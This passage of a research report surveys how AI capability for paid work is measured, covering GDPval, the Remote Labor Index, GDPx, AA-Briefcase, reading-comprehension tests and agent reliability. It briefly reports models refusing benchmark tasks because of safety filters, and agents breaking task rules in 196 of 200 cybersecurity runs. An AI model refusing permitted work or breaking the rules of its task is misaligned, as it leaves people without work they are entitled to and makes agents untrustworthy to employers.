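The three weakest dimensions are also the three that the method separates least well. The systems answered 56.8% of the questions that needed instrumental reasoning correctly and 58.8% of those that needed language, yet the estimates for the two dimensions are far apart. Nearly every question needed both, so the gap depends heavily on how the method attributes wrong answers to each dimension. Some individual results are also odd. GPT-4o-mini answered 48.7% of all questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.3%, but GPT-4o-mini has the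 higher estimate for instrumental reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall accuracy of the six systems but the highest estimate for object permanence. These results could reflect real strengths or errors in separating the dimensions.

The questions are almost all text, and few test long plans or the use of tools. No question reached level 5 on any dimension, and 97% of the language demands were at level 1 or 2, so a good language estimate comes mainly from easy material. The three OpenAI models were small or older, well behind the systems that lead tests of paid work. The team tested the models without a harness, and they note that a program that keeps track of what is happening in the background could supply much of the object permanence that a model lacks.

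#### What workers were asked

The other half of the study was a survey of employees in six areas of work, from warehousing to programming, with 410 respondents left after quality checks. Each chose the five activities that mattered most in their job. For each activity, they imagined equipping a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities the robot would need most. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and procedural memory received the most points across nearly all activities.

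These points measure how important a capability is to a task, not how much of it the task requires. A clerk might give language 40 points for processing invoices because the job is impossible without it, even though any recent model reads well enough. She might give object permanence no points because she has never had to think about it. The survey therefore doesn't set a threshold for models to meet.

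Prunty and colleagues scored how well each system suited each activity by combining the points and the capability estimates with a geometric mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. That helps a firm choose among the six models but is little help in deciding which work to hand over. In a case study of one company, the team drew the line between suitable and unsuitable activities at the median score, so half of the activities would count as suitable even if no model could do any of them. The team acknowledges that the scores are comparative and recommends that firms use them to decide what to pilot. They suggest rating workplace tasks for demand as they did the test questions, which would put the job and the system on the same scale.

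### Required accuracy and cost

Another approach is to ask how good the results must be, without listing the abilities needed to produce them. The answer depends partly on costs. In an invented example, a clerk makes no mistakes and costs $2 per invoice, while a system costs $0.20 per invoice plus $300 to correct each mistake. The system saves money only if its error rate is below 1.80 ÷ 300, or 0.6%, so its accuracy threshold is 99.4%. If each mistake cost $30 to correct, the threshold would be 94%. Making the system free to run would hardly change the 99.4% threshold, because nearly all the expense comes from mistakes.

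Maja Svanberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to computer vision in 2024, asking how accurate a system a task required and what that system would cost. Erdil cites their estimate that only 23% of the tasks that computer vision could take over would be cheaper to automate than to leave to people. Daron Acemoglu later used the 23% in his forecast for AI generally. He multiplied it by the roughly 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models might affect, and concluded that 4.6% of work would become cheaper over ten years. Erdil objects that Acemoglu treats future AI as a better version of today's language models. The 23% also depends on what vision systems cost at the time, and the cost of running a language model may be quite different.

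In more recent studies, workers judge the output itself. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements of AI responses to 12,078 examples of O*NET tasks. Each judge had experience of the work and rated how a manager would view the response, from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant the response was just good enough to use without edits, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

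Across 41 models, an average of 60% of responses scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. A firm that needs superior work would accept fewer than half as many responses as one that needs only adequate work. The share scoring at least 7 ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the written part of the job.

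The required success rate matters just as much. By mid-2024, the best models produced adequate work 60% of the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Even the best models of late 2025 reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take people about five minutes or less.

Tasks ten times as long had success rates only about 6.6 percentage points lower, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI's usefulness grows gradually rather than in sudden jumps. Particular tasks could still have sharp thresholds. If thousands of tasks each have a threshold at a different level, a steadily improving model will cross them a few at a time, and the average success rate will rise smoothly.

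These success rates are far higher than the 15.8% that Fable 5 achieved on the Remote Labor Index, even though the models tested were all older than Fable 5. The tasks were much easier to attempt. A language model had selected tasks where AI could reduce the time needed by at least a tenth, and responses were limited to 700 words. Every prompt contained all the necessary information, so the models didn't have to open a file or ask anyone a question. The workers who judged the responses may also have missed mistakes that a customer would find later. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) uses the same ratings to test whether language models can judge work as the workers do, and it treats the workers' verdicts as the standard to match, not as objective truth.

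A worker's rejection shows that a response fell below the threshold, but not why. The system may have misread the request, lacked a fact or used the wrong tone. Finding the cause requires another kind of test.

### Changing one condition at a time

ADeLe and the method built on it look for causes by comparing questions that demand more of an ability with questions that demand less. Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as causal. However, questions that demand more planning usually demand more of other things too, so a system may fail them for another reason. Comparing a model with its predecessor has the same problem. An experimenter can rule out most of these other explanations by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same.

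In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion trials, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. This suggests that AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information, but the more persuasive groups might also have been better at choosing arguments or sounding friendly.

The researchers therefore made the AI write shorter messages and reply more slowly. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, but the constrained version wrote about 55 words and took 92 seconds, much as the debaters did. People were randomly assigned to the two versions, so differences between the groups of people could not explain a difference in results. The AI's lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The conversations had almost as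 many turns as before, so the drop was not due to people losing interest.

This is good evidence that the AI's speed and volume gave it the advantage, but the researchers changed both, so it doesn't show which mattered. The AI's claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Coaching had led the debaters to make 54% more claims without a clear gain in persuasion, but that was only about 1.6 extra claims per conversation, too few for a strong test of whether claims are what persuades people.

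Removing an ability can show that an AI's success depends on it, as the constrained trial did, but not that adding more of it would improve results. Speed would be a limiting capability if writing even faster persuaded more people, which the trial did not show. OpenAI came closer to testing for limits when it varied the context and reasoning effort it gave models in GDPval, its test of professional tasks.

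A firm could test whether one of the dimensions Prunty and colleagues found weakest limits an agent by supplying that ability from outside. For example, it could give the agent a program that tracks every open invoice, then run the same batch with and without the program, keeping the model, budget and standard the same. If the agent completed more invoices with the program, failing to track them was one of its limits. If nothing changed, the firm would have to check that the agent had used the program, and then try raising a second ability together with the first.

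## How AI systems perform on tasks people are paid to do

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) reported in September 2025 that industry experts judged 47.6% of one AI model's work to be at least as good as a professional's. A month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) found that the best agent matched the professional on only 2.5% of freelance projects. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha et al., 2026) attributes the disagreement partly to both teams having assembled their own tasks. Models can't have changed much in a month, so most of the gap must come from differences in how the two trials work, which give some clues to what AI systems lack.

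### Expert comparisons in GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's test of office work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. Each task is a written request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

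Another expert from the same occupation then ranks the human's work and the models' work without knowing which is which. One comparison takes over an hour. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a single ranking is weak evidence, but an average over hundreds is more reliable. Some graders may have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

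The 47.6% figure is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which did especially well on layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude led on every type of file except plain text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that attractive formatting may have swayed the graders. Different occupations also produce different types of file, so Claude's lead on most file types might come from the kind of work involved.

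GPT-5's work was often usable even when it lost the comparison with a professional's. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Catastrophic ratings, for failures such as a wrong diagnosis, made up about 3% of all ratings. In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining ratings, nearly half, were for work that was usable but weaker than the professional's.

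#### How much time GPT-5 would save

GPT-5 finished these tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but somebody still has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a professional would need if they tried the model once and did the task themselves whenever the result fell short:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, H is the time the professional needs alone and w is the model's win rate. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average, and doing the task alone took 404. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, T comes to about 360 minutes, so the professional would work only 1.12 times as fast as they would alone. GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of the time, would slow them down.

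By this formula, a model as fast as GPT-5 starts to save time when its win rate passes (M + R) ÷ H, or about 28%. If the review took 30 minutes, the threshold would fall to about 9%. Making the model faster would barely change the threshold. The formula leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which makes it too favourable to AI in some occupations. But it can also understate the time AI saves, because it assumes that the professional starts again after every loss, and many of GPT-5's losing deliverables would have needed only some improvement.

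#### What raised and lowered GPT-5's results

OpenAI also found that o3 and GPT-5 did better when allowed more reasoning effort, meaning more computation before they answer. Another experiment tried to reduce GPT-5's formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files into images and inspect every page. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

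GPT-5 could already read images, so part of what had held it back was not looking at the files it made. The researchers also let it fetch material from the internet and had a second copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts, so checking may not account for the whole gain. Most of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors, which suggests that GPT-5 also had trouble seeing or fixing what was wrong.

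In a further experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find particular figures, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

#### Results in November 2026

The models in the original study are now more than a year old. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives newer models the 220 public tasks, a command line and a web browser, and converts blind comparisons of their work into Elo ratings. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 fifth, with a rating of 1836, and Gemini 4 Carbon fourteenth, with 1733. On the usual Elo scale, that 103-point gap means Claude Opus 5.5 should win about 64% of comparisons between the two. The ratings show which model does better work, but they can't be converted into the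 share of tasks on which an expert would choose a model's work over a professional's.

### Completed projects as tests

The Remote Labor Index measures agents' work against work that freelancers delivered. The highest automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, though bigger budgets and the use of a second agent as a critic may account for part of the increase.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built *Agents' Last Exam* from completed projects in a wider range of fields. More than 250 professionals submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent has five hours to finish each task on a remote computer with the input files and the software that people in the field use. A program then scores the output, mostly by comparing it with a reference that the agent can't see. Many tasks have a minimum condition.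 For example, a planned path for a cutting tool scores zero if the tool would hit something, however accurate the rest of the path is.

In June 2026 the best system was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, which earned full marks on 24.0% of 152 tasks. It passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest group and none in the hardest. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* quotes Yiyou Sun, a core author, as saying that the team wanted to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. The higher score of 45.9% on Snorkel AI's version 1.1 doesn't show progress on the same work, because that version has only 122 tasks.

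### Searching for the information

APEX-Agents (Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), a test by the data company Mercor, requires AI agents to find facts before using them, as people often must at work. Agents had to search through files and use several applications to complete tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In January 2026, the best of eight agents, running Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 24.0% of its first attempts.

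The research firm SemiAnalysis published a harder test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, software, biology, finance and law, and agents had up to eight hours for each task. Under30CEO describes a finance task in which a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find what it needs in roughly 2,000 files. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report by the Turkish technology site Tamindir, puts Opus 5.5 first with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

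All 20 models scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Each field has equal weight, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged about 14.7% on the other nine, which means law and finance alone don't explain the low totals. Models may still be able to do some legal work. When Sun and colleagues counted partial credit, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 earned about 50–55% on business and legal tasks. If every model scores zero, the result can't show which is closer to succeeding or what ability they lack.

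Some GDPx failures don't reflect a lack of ability, because a model that could do a task but refuses it is counted as having failed. According to Tamindir, SemiAnalysis found that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra would come first if the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks were excluded. Models also broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity runs, which could make an agent unusable to an employer even if its answer were correct.

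#### Who benefits from low scores

SemiAnalysis got its tasks from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI developers. Mercor, Scale AI and Snorkel AI also sell data for training or evaluating AI. These companies gain by choosing tasks that models fail, because a developer whose model scores zero in law has a reason to buy legal data. OpenAI has the opposite interest because it sells models that GDPval measures, although it published a result that put Anthropic first.

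These interests don't make the scores wrong, and Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis accepted only partners whose tasks passed its quality checks at the first attempt. But they do affect how well the scores apply to other work, since a data company has little reason to include the many easy tasks that fill a working day. SemiAnalysis also left out government, property and insurance because it expects AI to earn its first large revenues elsewhere. Outsiders can't examine most of the Berkeley tasks, because Sun's team released only about a tenth of them to prevent developers from training models on the rest.

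### What changes when scores collapse

The trials differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Trial | Where the information is | Length | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | In the request and its files | 7 hours of human work on average | An expert rates it at least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% (September 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | In the brief and its files | 28.9 hours of human work on average | Evaluators find it at least as acceptable as the freelancer's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
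| Agents' Last Exam | In the instructions and input files | Hours to weeks of human work | Full marks, mostly from automatic checks | 24.0% (June 2026) |
| GDPx | Spread over as many as 2,000 files | Up to 8 hours for the agent | A pass on a single attempt | 12% (November 2026) |

#### Missing context

OpenAI's experiment with shortened requests is the best evidence that missing context lowers scores, because the underlying tasks stayed the same. It suggests that AI systems are limited by their ability to find relevant information and work out what a client wants. SemiAnalysis criticises GDPval for usually supplying both the information and a description of what the client wants. GDPx does not, but its tasks differ from GDPval's in many other ways, so nobody can attribute its lower scores to searching alone.

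Somerstep and colleagues tested whether an agent would ask for missing information. They gave the model Kimi K2.5 about 3,200 simulated office scenarios that left out important details, which a simulated user could supply. The agent most often asked for only some of the missing details, then frequently completed the job anyway. In versions that included all the details, it generally took the right steps in the right order, scoring 4.08 out of 5, but made only about 60% of the necessary tool calls correctly. Help from the user improved the overall sequence of steps but made the tool calls less accurate. Kimi also wrote the scenarios and played the user and the tools, so results could differ with real colleagues and software.

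Missing context can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where the agent receives everything the freelancer had.

#### Length

AI systems' win rates on GDPval were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Remote Labor Index projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks, so length probably accounts for some of the gap between the two sets of results. A long project gives an agent more chances to make a mistake and requires it to keep more decisions consistent. But it may also involve harder material or more files, and neither trial separates the effect of length from the effects of these other factors. The research organisation METR measures the effect of length more directly by estimating time horizons, mainly from software tasks.

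Few agents ran out of time in the Berkeley test, where only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. Extra computation didn't reliably help. Codex with GPT-5.5 used about 390 hours across the three groups of tasks and passed 24.0%, while the Berkeley team's simpler harness used about 52 hours with the same model and passed 23.0%.

#### File formats and software

Professional files often require specialized software. About a third of the public Berkeley tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, but agents seldom used one and wrote scripts instead. One possible reason they fail is that they can't operate the software.

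Results from Sun and colleagues cast doubt on this. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 23.3% of the 105 tasks that an agent can attempt from the command line alone, almost the same as its 24.0% on the whole set. The command-line tasks may be harder in other respects, but graphical software can't be the obstacle in most of the failures on them.

The researchers also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. They think an agent that doesn't know which program engineers normally use for a job writes a script instead. But bad planning could produce the same errors, and the classification covers only one agent. Giving the agent the missing knowledge, for example in a short guide to the usual method, would test their explanation better.

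#### All-or-nothing grading

The same work can get a score three times as high or as low depending on how strictly a test treats small errors. Surge AI, which also sells training data, asked models to answer questions about 100 long professional documents in a test called GDP.pdf. GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the grading criteria but met all of them on only 25% of the tasks. If a model meets each criterion 76.76% of the time and its errors are independent, it will fully pass a task with five criteria about 27% of the time. The best result in Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, a later run of the test, is only 33.4%, by Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

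The Berkeley results show the same effect. On the easiest group of tasks, Codex had an average score of 64.7% but got full marks on only 38.1% of them, so it must have averaged about 43% on the tasks it failed. In the hardest group, it passed no tasks and averaged 11.2%. Strict grading explains much less of the failure there, because many of the deliverables were far from complete.

Whether full marks are the right standard depends on the work. An analyst can correct a wrong date in a report in a minute, but a machinist can't use a cutting path that is only mostly safe. If a model meets most criteria but rarely all of them, it is most likely limited by inconsistent accuracy. A model that earns little partial credit probably lacks knowledge or the ability to plan.

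#### What remains unexplained

Possible reasons why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave such different results in autumn 2025 include differences in task length, file types and occupations. Context and strict grading don't explain the gap, because both benchmarks supplied the information needed for the tasks and compared the AI's work with a professional's. Sun and colleagues estimate that GDPval covers 16 of their 55 fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. Splitting the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects into shorter stages and keeping the same graders would show how much of the difference comes from length.

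The harness also confounds comparisons between models. The Berkeley team found that the choice of model accounted for about three times as much of the variation as the choice of harness, but the harness could still matter a lot. Opus 4.7 passed 20.4% of the tasks in the coding tool Cursor and 13.2% in Claude Code. That seven-point gap is larger than many of the differences between models that people cite as evidence of progress.

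### Estimated time savings across all occupations

Even the broadest of these trials covers only digital work and tests whether an agent can do the whole job. EconEvals, which Wan and colleagues published in July 2026, covers nearly the whole US economy and is the source of the simulated time savings from chatbots mentioned earlier. A language model playing the worker makes up a job history and an employer, reads a chatbot's answer to a realistic request, and then estimates the time saved. Wan and colleagues run each simulation three times and take the median.

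In one example, a computer programmer takes 60 minutes to design a workflow diagram, and a chatbot saves 25 of them. Reading through the existing program takes 45 minutes, and the chatbot saves only 10, presumably because a chatbot outside the firm's systems doesn't have access to all of the code.

The team found that in 46.6% of occupations, current models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's rubric, which doesn't go through a task step by step, gives 68.7%. For tasks with small savings, the most common obstacle was physical work. Others included live interaction, monitoring events as they happen, and the privacy and proprietary software limits already described. An agent with access to a firm's software might overcome some of these obstacles, so the 46.6% figure doesn't apply to agents.

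The savings also suggest that chatbots can already supply writing and reading comprehension. Occupations in which these skills are important tended to have many tasks with savings of at least a quarter. The correlation was 0.75 for each skill, compared with 0.29 for science. When Wan and colleagues counted only tasks with savings of at least half, the skill ratings explained just 8.5% of the differences between occupations, so the ratings are much less useful for predicting where chatbots will do most of the work.

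These estimates depend on a language model's assumptions about how people work, and Wan and colleagues did not time real workers. EconEvals also includes written test questions for each occupation, and they compared scores on these with GDPval's results. The rank correlation averaged 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce and GDPval's more than $500,000, so an inexpensive test can reproduce much of the ranking that paid experts give.

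EconEvals uses a language model as judge, and its scores show only whether an answer is better or worse than one from a reference model, o3-mini. Of the 37 sets of real users' questions that had a clear winner, 35 were won by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, ahead of stronger systems such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge may have favoured its style. EconEvals also checks that each of its invented requests contains everything needed to answer it, as GDPval's requests do, so the agreement between the two tests is little evidence about jobs in which the worker first has to find the information.

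## Reading comprehension

Jobs in which the worker first has to find the information require more than understanding sentences, but people call all of it reading comprehension. The term covers at least four abilities:

1. answering questions about a passage
2. finding a fact in a long text
3. combining facts from several documents
4. working out what a job requires from records that are scattered and may conflict

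Employers rarely need to distinguish them, because a clerk who can do the first can usually learn to do the fourth. AI systems have been excellent at the first for years but still often fail at the fourth.

O*NET defines reading comprehension as understanding written sentences and paragraphs in work-related documents. It rates the importance of 35 skills from 1 to 5, and reading comprehension has one of the highest average ratings, along with active listening, speaking and critical thinking. O*NET also rates the required level of each skill from 0 to 7, with examples to guide the raters. Reading the instructions for a form is level 2, reading a memo about new personnel policies is level 4, and reading a journal article about surgical procedures is level 6.

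In all three examples, the reader already has the right document. O*NET treats finding it as a separate work activity, "getting information". A model could therefore read at level 6 and still be unable to do a job that O*NET puts at level 4. For example, a firm might have several memos about personnel policies, and the model might rely on one that the firm has since withdrawn.

### Passing the human baseline

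Stanford researchers released the best-known test of the first ability, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in 2016. It has more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a run of words in the paragraph. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft matched the expected answer exactly on 82.4% and 82.7% of questions, just above the human score of 82.3%. The human score came from comparing one person's answers with other people's, so some of the errors counted against people were only disagreements about where a phrase should begin or end.

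In SQuAD's first version, the answer was always in the paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that best fitted the wording of the question. Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed this in 2017 by adding to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36% on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. The second version, in 2018, added more than 50,000 questions whose answers were not in the paragraph, so a system also had to recognise when to give no answer.

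The OECD asked computer scientists which questions on its Survey of Adult Skills, a test designed for people, AI could answer at the time. It didn't run any AI systems on the test. The literacy questions involve everyday texts such as notices and web pages. The computer scientists estimated that AI could answer 55% of these questions in 2016 and about 80% in 2021. Both estimates were made before ChatGPT, and short everyday texts are no longer a useful test of leading models.

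### Long documents

Early tests of the second ability hid one sentence in a long text and required the model to find it. Models soon did this almost perfectly, partly because the question and the sentence shared words. The NoLiMa test, which Ali Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes those shared words. For example, a model may have to identify which character has been to Dresden when the text only mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, so the model must know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 *tokens* (the pieces of words that models process), or roughly 24,000 words. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this difficulty is common at work, where the relevant message often doesn't contain the words a person would search for.

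Newer tests combine the second and third abilities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page also lists AA-LCR, in which models draw conclusions from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The firm now classifies AA-LCR as a legacy test and uses Surge AI's GDP.pdf in its main index instead. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, GDP.pdf gives the model the full text of every page at once, along with page images if the model can read images. The model has no tools and needs none, because its input contains all the evidence.

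Even so, the best score was only 33.2%, by GPT-6 Astra, when Artificial Analysis (2026) added the test to its index in September, and it had barely risen by November.

All-or-nothing grading lowers these scores, but GPT-5.5 still fully passed 25% of the tasks in Surge AI's own run. The tasks have about 13 criteria each, so it would have passed only about 3% if its errors had been independent and evenly spread. Tasks with fewer criteria are easier to pass, which could explain part of the difference, but GPT-5.5 probably handled some documents completely and missed a lot in others. An employer could use such a model more easily if someone could predict which documents it would handle badly.

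### AA-Briefcase

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (June 2026) introduced a test of the fourth ability. It has 91 tasks in four projects, each representing several weeks of work in areas such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. Specialists from companies including Google and McKinsey wrote the tasks from their own experience. The agent has to produce financial models, board presentations and similar documents from nearly 2,000 source files, which contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of these sources contradict each other, as they would in a real company.

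The agent can take up to 500 turns per task, has no internet access and can't ask anyone questions. It starts each task without its earlier work, so the test doesn't measure memory between sessions. Language models grade each deliverable against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and also compare it with another model's for quality of analysis and presentation. The models that grade against the criteria don't have the source files, so they rely on the list to specify what a correct answer contains.

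Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model at launch, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria. The launch article gives no score for human professionals, who might also miss some criteria, so the 3% doesn't show how far the model was from a competent employee. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported in July that Fable 5 met 56% of the criteria on average, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 met 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met 41.8%.

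#### How the errors change

Weaker models most often failed to carry out the task at all. They missed relevant files, submitted something unusable or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often left out a requirement, either one in the request or one that appeared only in the source files. Models at every level often produced wrong or unfinished analysis.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the stronger models' failures as less obvious. They may also be more expensive for an employer. Anyone can see that a spreadsheet won't open, but only someone who knows the source files will notice that a forecast doesn't account for a decision from week two.

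Artificial Analysis also worked out how many source files a model had to read to meet each criterion. The stronger models passed about 55% of the criteria that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models' pass rates fell further.

The 15-point drop suggests that combining files is difficult. But the stronger models already failed 45% of the criteria that required no files, so the number of files alone can't explain most of their failures. Criteria that need many files could also involve harder analysis, while those that need none could concern layout or following instructions.

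#### Later results

Newer models have overtaken Fable 5. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 equal overall. Fable 5.1 was ahead on analysis and on the criteria, and Opus 5 was ahead on presentation. Artificial Analysis has since recalculated the ratings, so they can't be compared with those from the launch.

In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a rating of 1811. Opus 5, from July, had 1653, so Sonnet 5.5 should win about 71% of comparisons between them. The rating combines presentation with correctness, so some of the gain may not come from better reading.

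A harder test on tax work suggests that complete answers are still rare. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has 50 assignments based on 1,789 files, and agents have to notice issues that the client may have overlooked. The best model, again Sonnet 5.5, met at least 95% of the criteria on 10.8% of its attempts. Tax work also requires specialist knowledge, so reading explains only part of this low score. The best result is similar on GDPx, where agents may have to search even larger collections of files.

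### A later message that changes the price

An agent can understand every document and still get the answer wrong. In an invented example, a firm asks an agent how much it owes a supplier for 1,000 boxes. The contract sets the price at $42 a box. The delivery log shows that 400 boxes arrived on 24 February and 600 on 5 March, and the supplier has invoiced the firm for $42,000. But on 2 March, the purchasing manager wrote in a chat channel, "Spoke to Dana, 38 from the 1st, paperwork to follow."

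The firm owes (400 × $42) + (600 × $38), or $39,600. The agent approves $42,000.

The agent would correctly explain any one of these documents if shown it alone. To get the total right, it also has to find the message, which contains neither the supplier's name nor the word "price". It then has to connect Dana with the supplier and 38 with the price of a box, realise that the message is newer than the contract and comes from someone who can agree prices, and apply the new price only to the March delivery. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), another test of office work, treats making this kind of connection between files as a separate ability, and reports that agents working across dozens of related files often leave out critical information or contradict themselves.

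The wrong answer can itself be a clue. If the agent had approved $38,000, it must have found the message and then applied the new price to all the boxes. The answer of $42,000 is harder to interpret, because four different failures would produce it:

- **Search:** the agent never opened the message.
- **Memory:** it read the message, but by the time it did the calculation, the harness had shortened or deleted that part of its record.
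- **Attention:** the message was still in the text the model was working from, but the model did not use it.
- **Reading:** the model considered the message next to the contract and did not understand that one changed the other.

### Telling the causes apart

The agent's log shows whether it opened the message, which is enough to identify some search failures. To tell the other failures apart, an experimenter could give the same agent the same question under four conditions, starting with the easiest.

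| What the agent gets | What a failure suggests if the agent passed every easier condition |
|---|---|
| Only the contract, delivery log, invoice and message | Reading |
| Those four documents among hundreds of others, all in one prompt | Attention |
| The four documents, then hours of other work before the calculation, with the harness condensing its record as usual | Memory |
| Access to 2,000 files, none of which it has opened | Search |

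The experimenter would need many such cases, with different prices and dates, and several runs of each, because an agent might succeed once by luck. In the hardest condition, the experimenter could also show the agent the message just before the calculation. If that corrected the total, the agent could read and use the message, but had failed to find it or remember it.

Among existing tests, GDP.pdf resembles the second of these conditions and AA-Briefcase resembles the last. The low scores on GDP.pdf show that agents would still make many mistakes if they always found the right file. But the two tests use different tasks, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much searching adds to the difficulty.

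*StagedWorkspace* (2026) comes closer to the experiment. It keeps the user interface the same and changes only how agents view the files, testing them on the APEX-Agents tasks and a set of numerical questions about US Treasury publications. It examines a cause of errors unrelated to the model's abilities. An agent may search an index of extracted text, open the original file and edit a copy, and these may not all be the same version. If the index still contains last year's contract, an agent that reads perfectly will report last year's price because of a fault in the harness.

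The agent might also notice the conflict and choose the contract, because it doesn't know whether this firm accepts a price change by chat message. Telling it the firm's rule would show whether that was the reason. An agent in AA-Briefcase can only note its assumption when it submits the work, so the test can't distinguish an agent that would have asked about the rule from one that would have paid the invoice without asking.

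## Reliability

*Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. Two systems with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. If the firm ran its agent a second time on the same files, the agent might find the purchasing manager's message and approve $39,600 for the boxes instead of $42,000. Its success rate over the two runs would be 50%, and the firm would have little basis for predicting how it would handle the next invoice.

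### Four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions. Its approach comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers study how a system fails as well as how often.

| Dimension | Question | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | They ran every task five times under the same conditions |
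| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | They made tools fail, altered data formats and reworded each request five ways |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is right? | They asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious are the results? | A language model looked for violations, such as a wrong refund |

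The Princeton University team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and reason over several steps. The other was τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which an agent talks to airline passengers and changes their bookings or issues refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

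The overall reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

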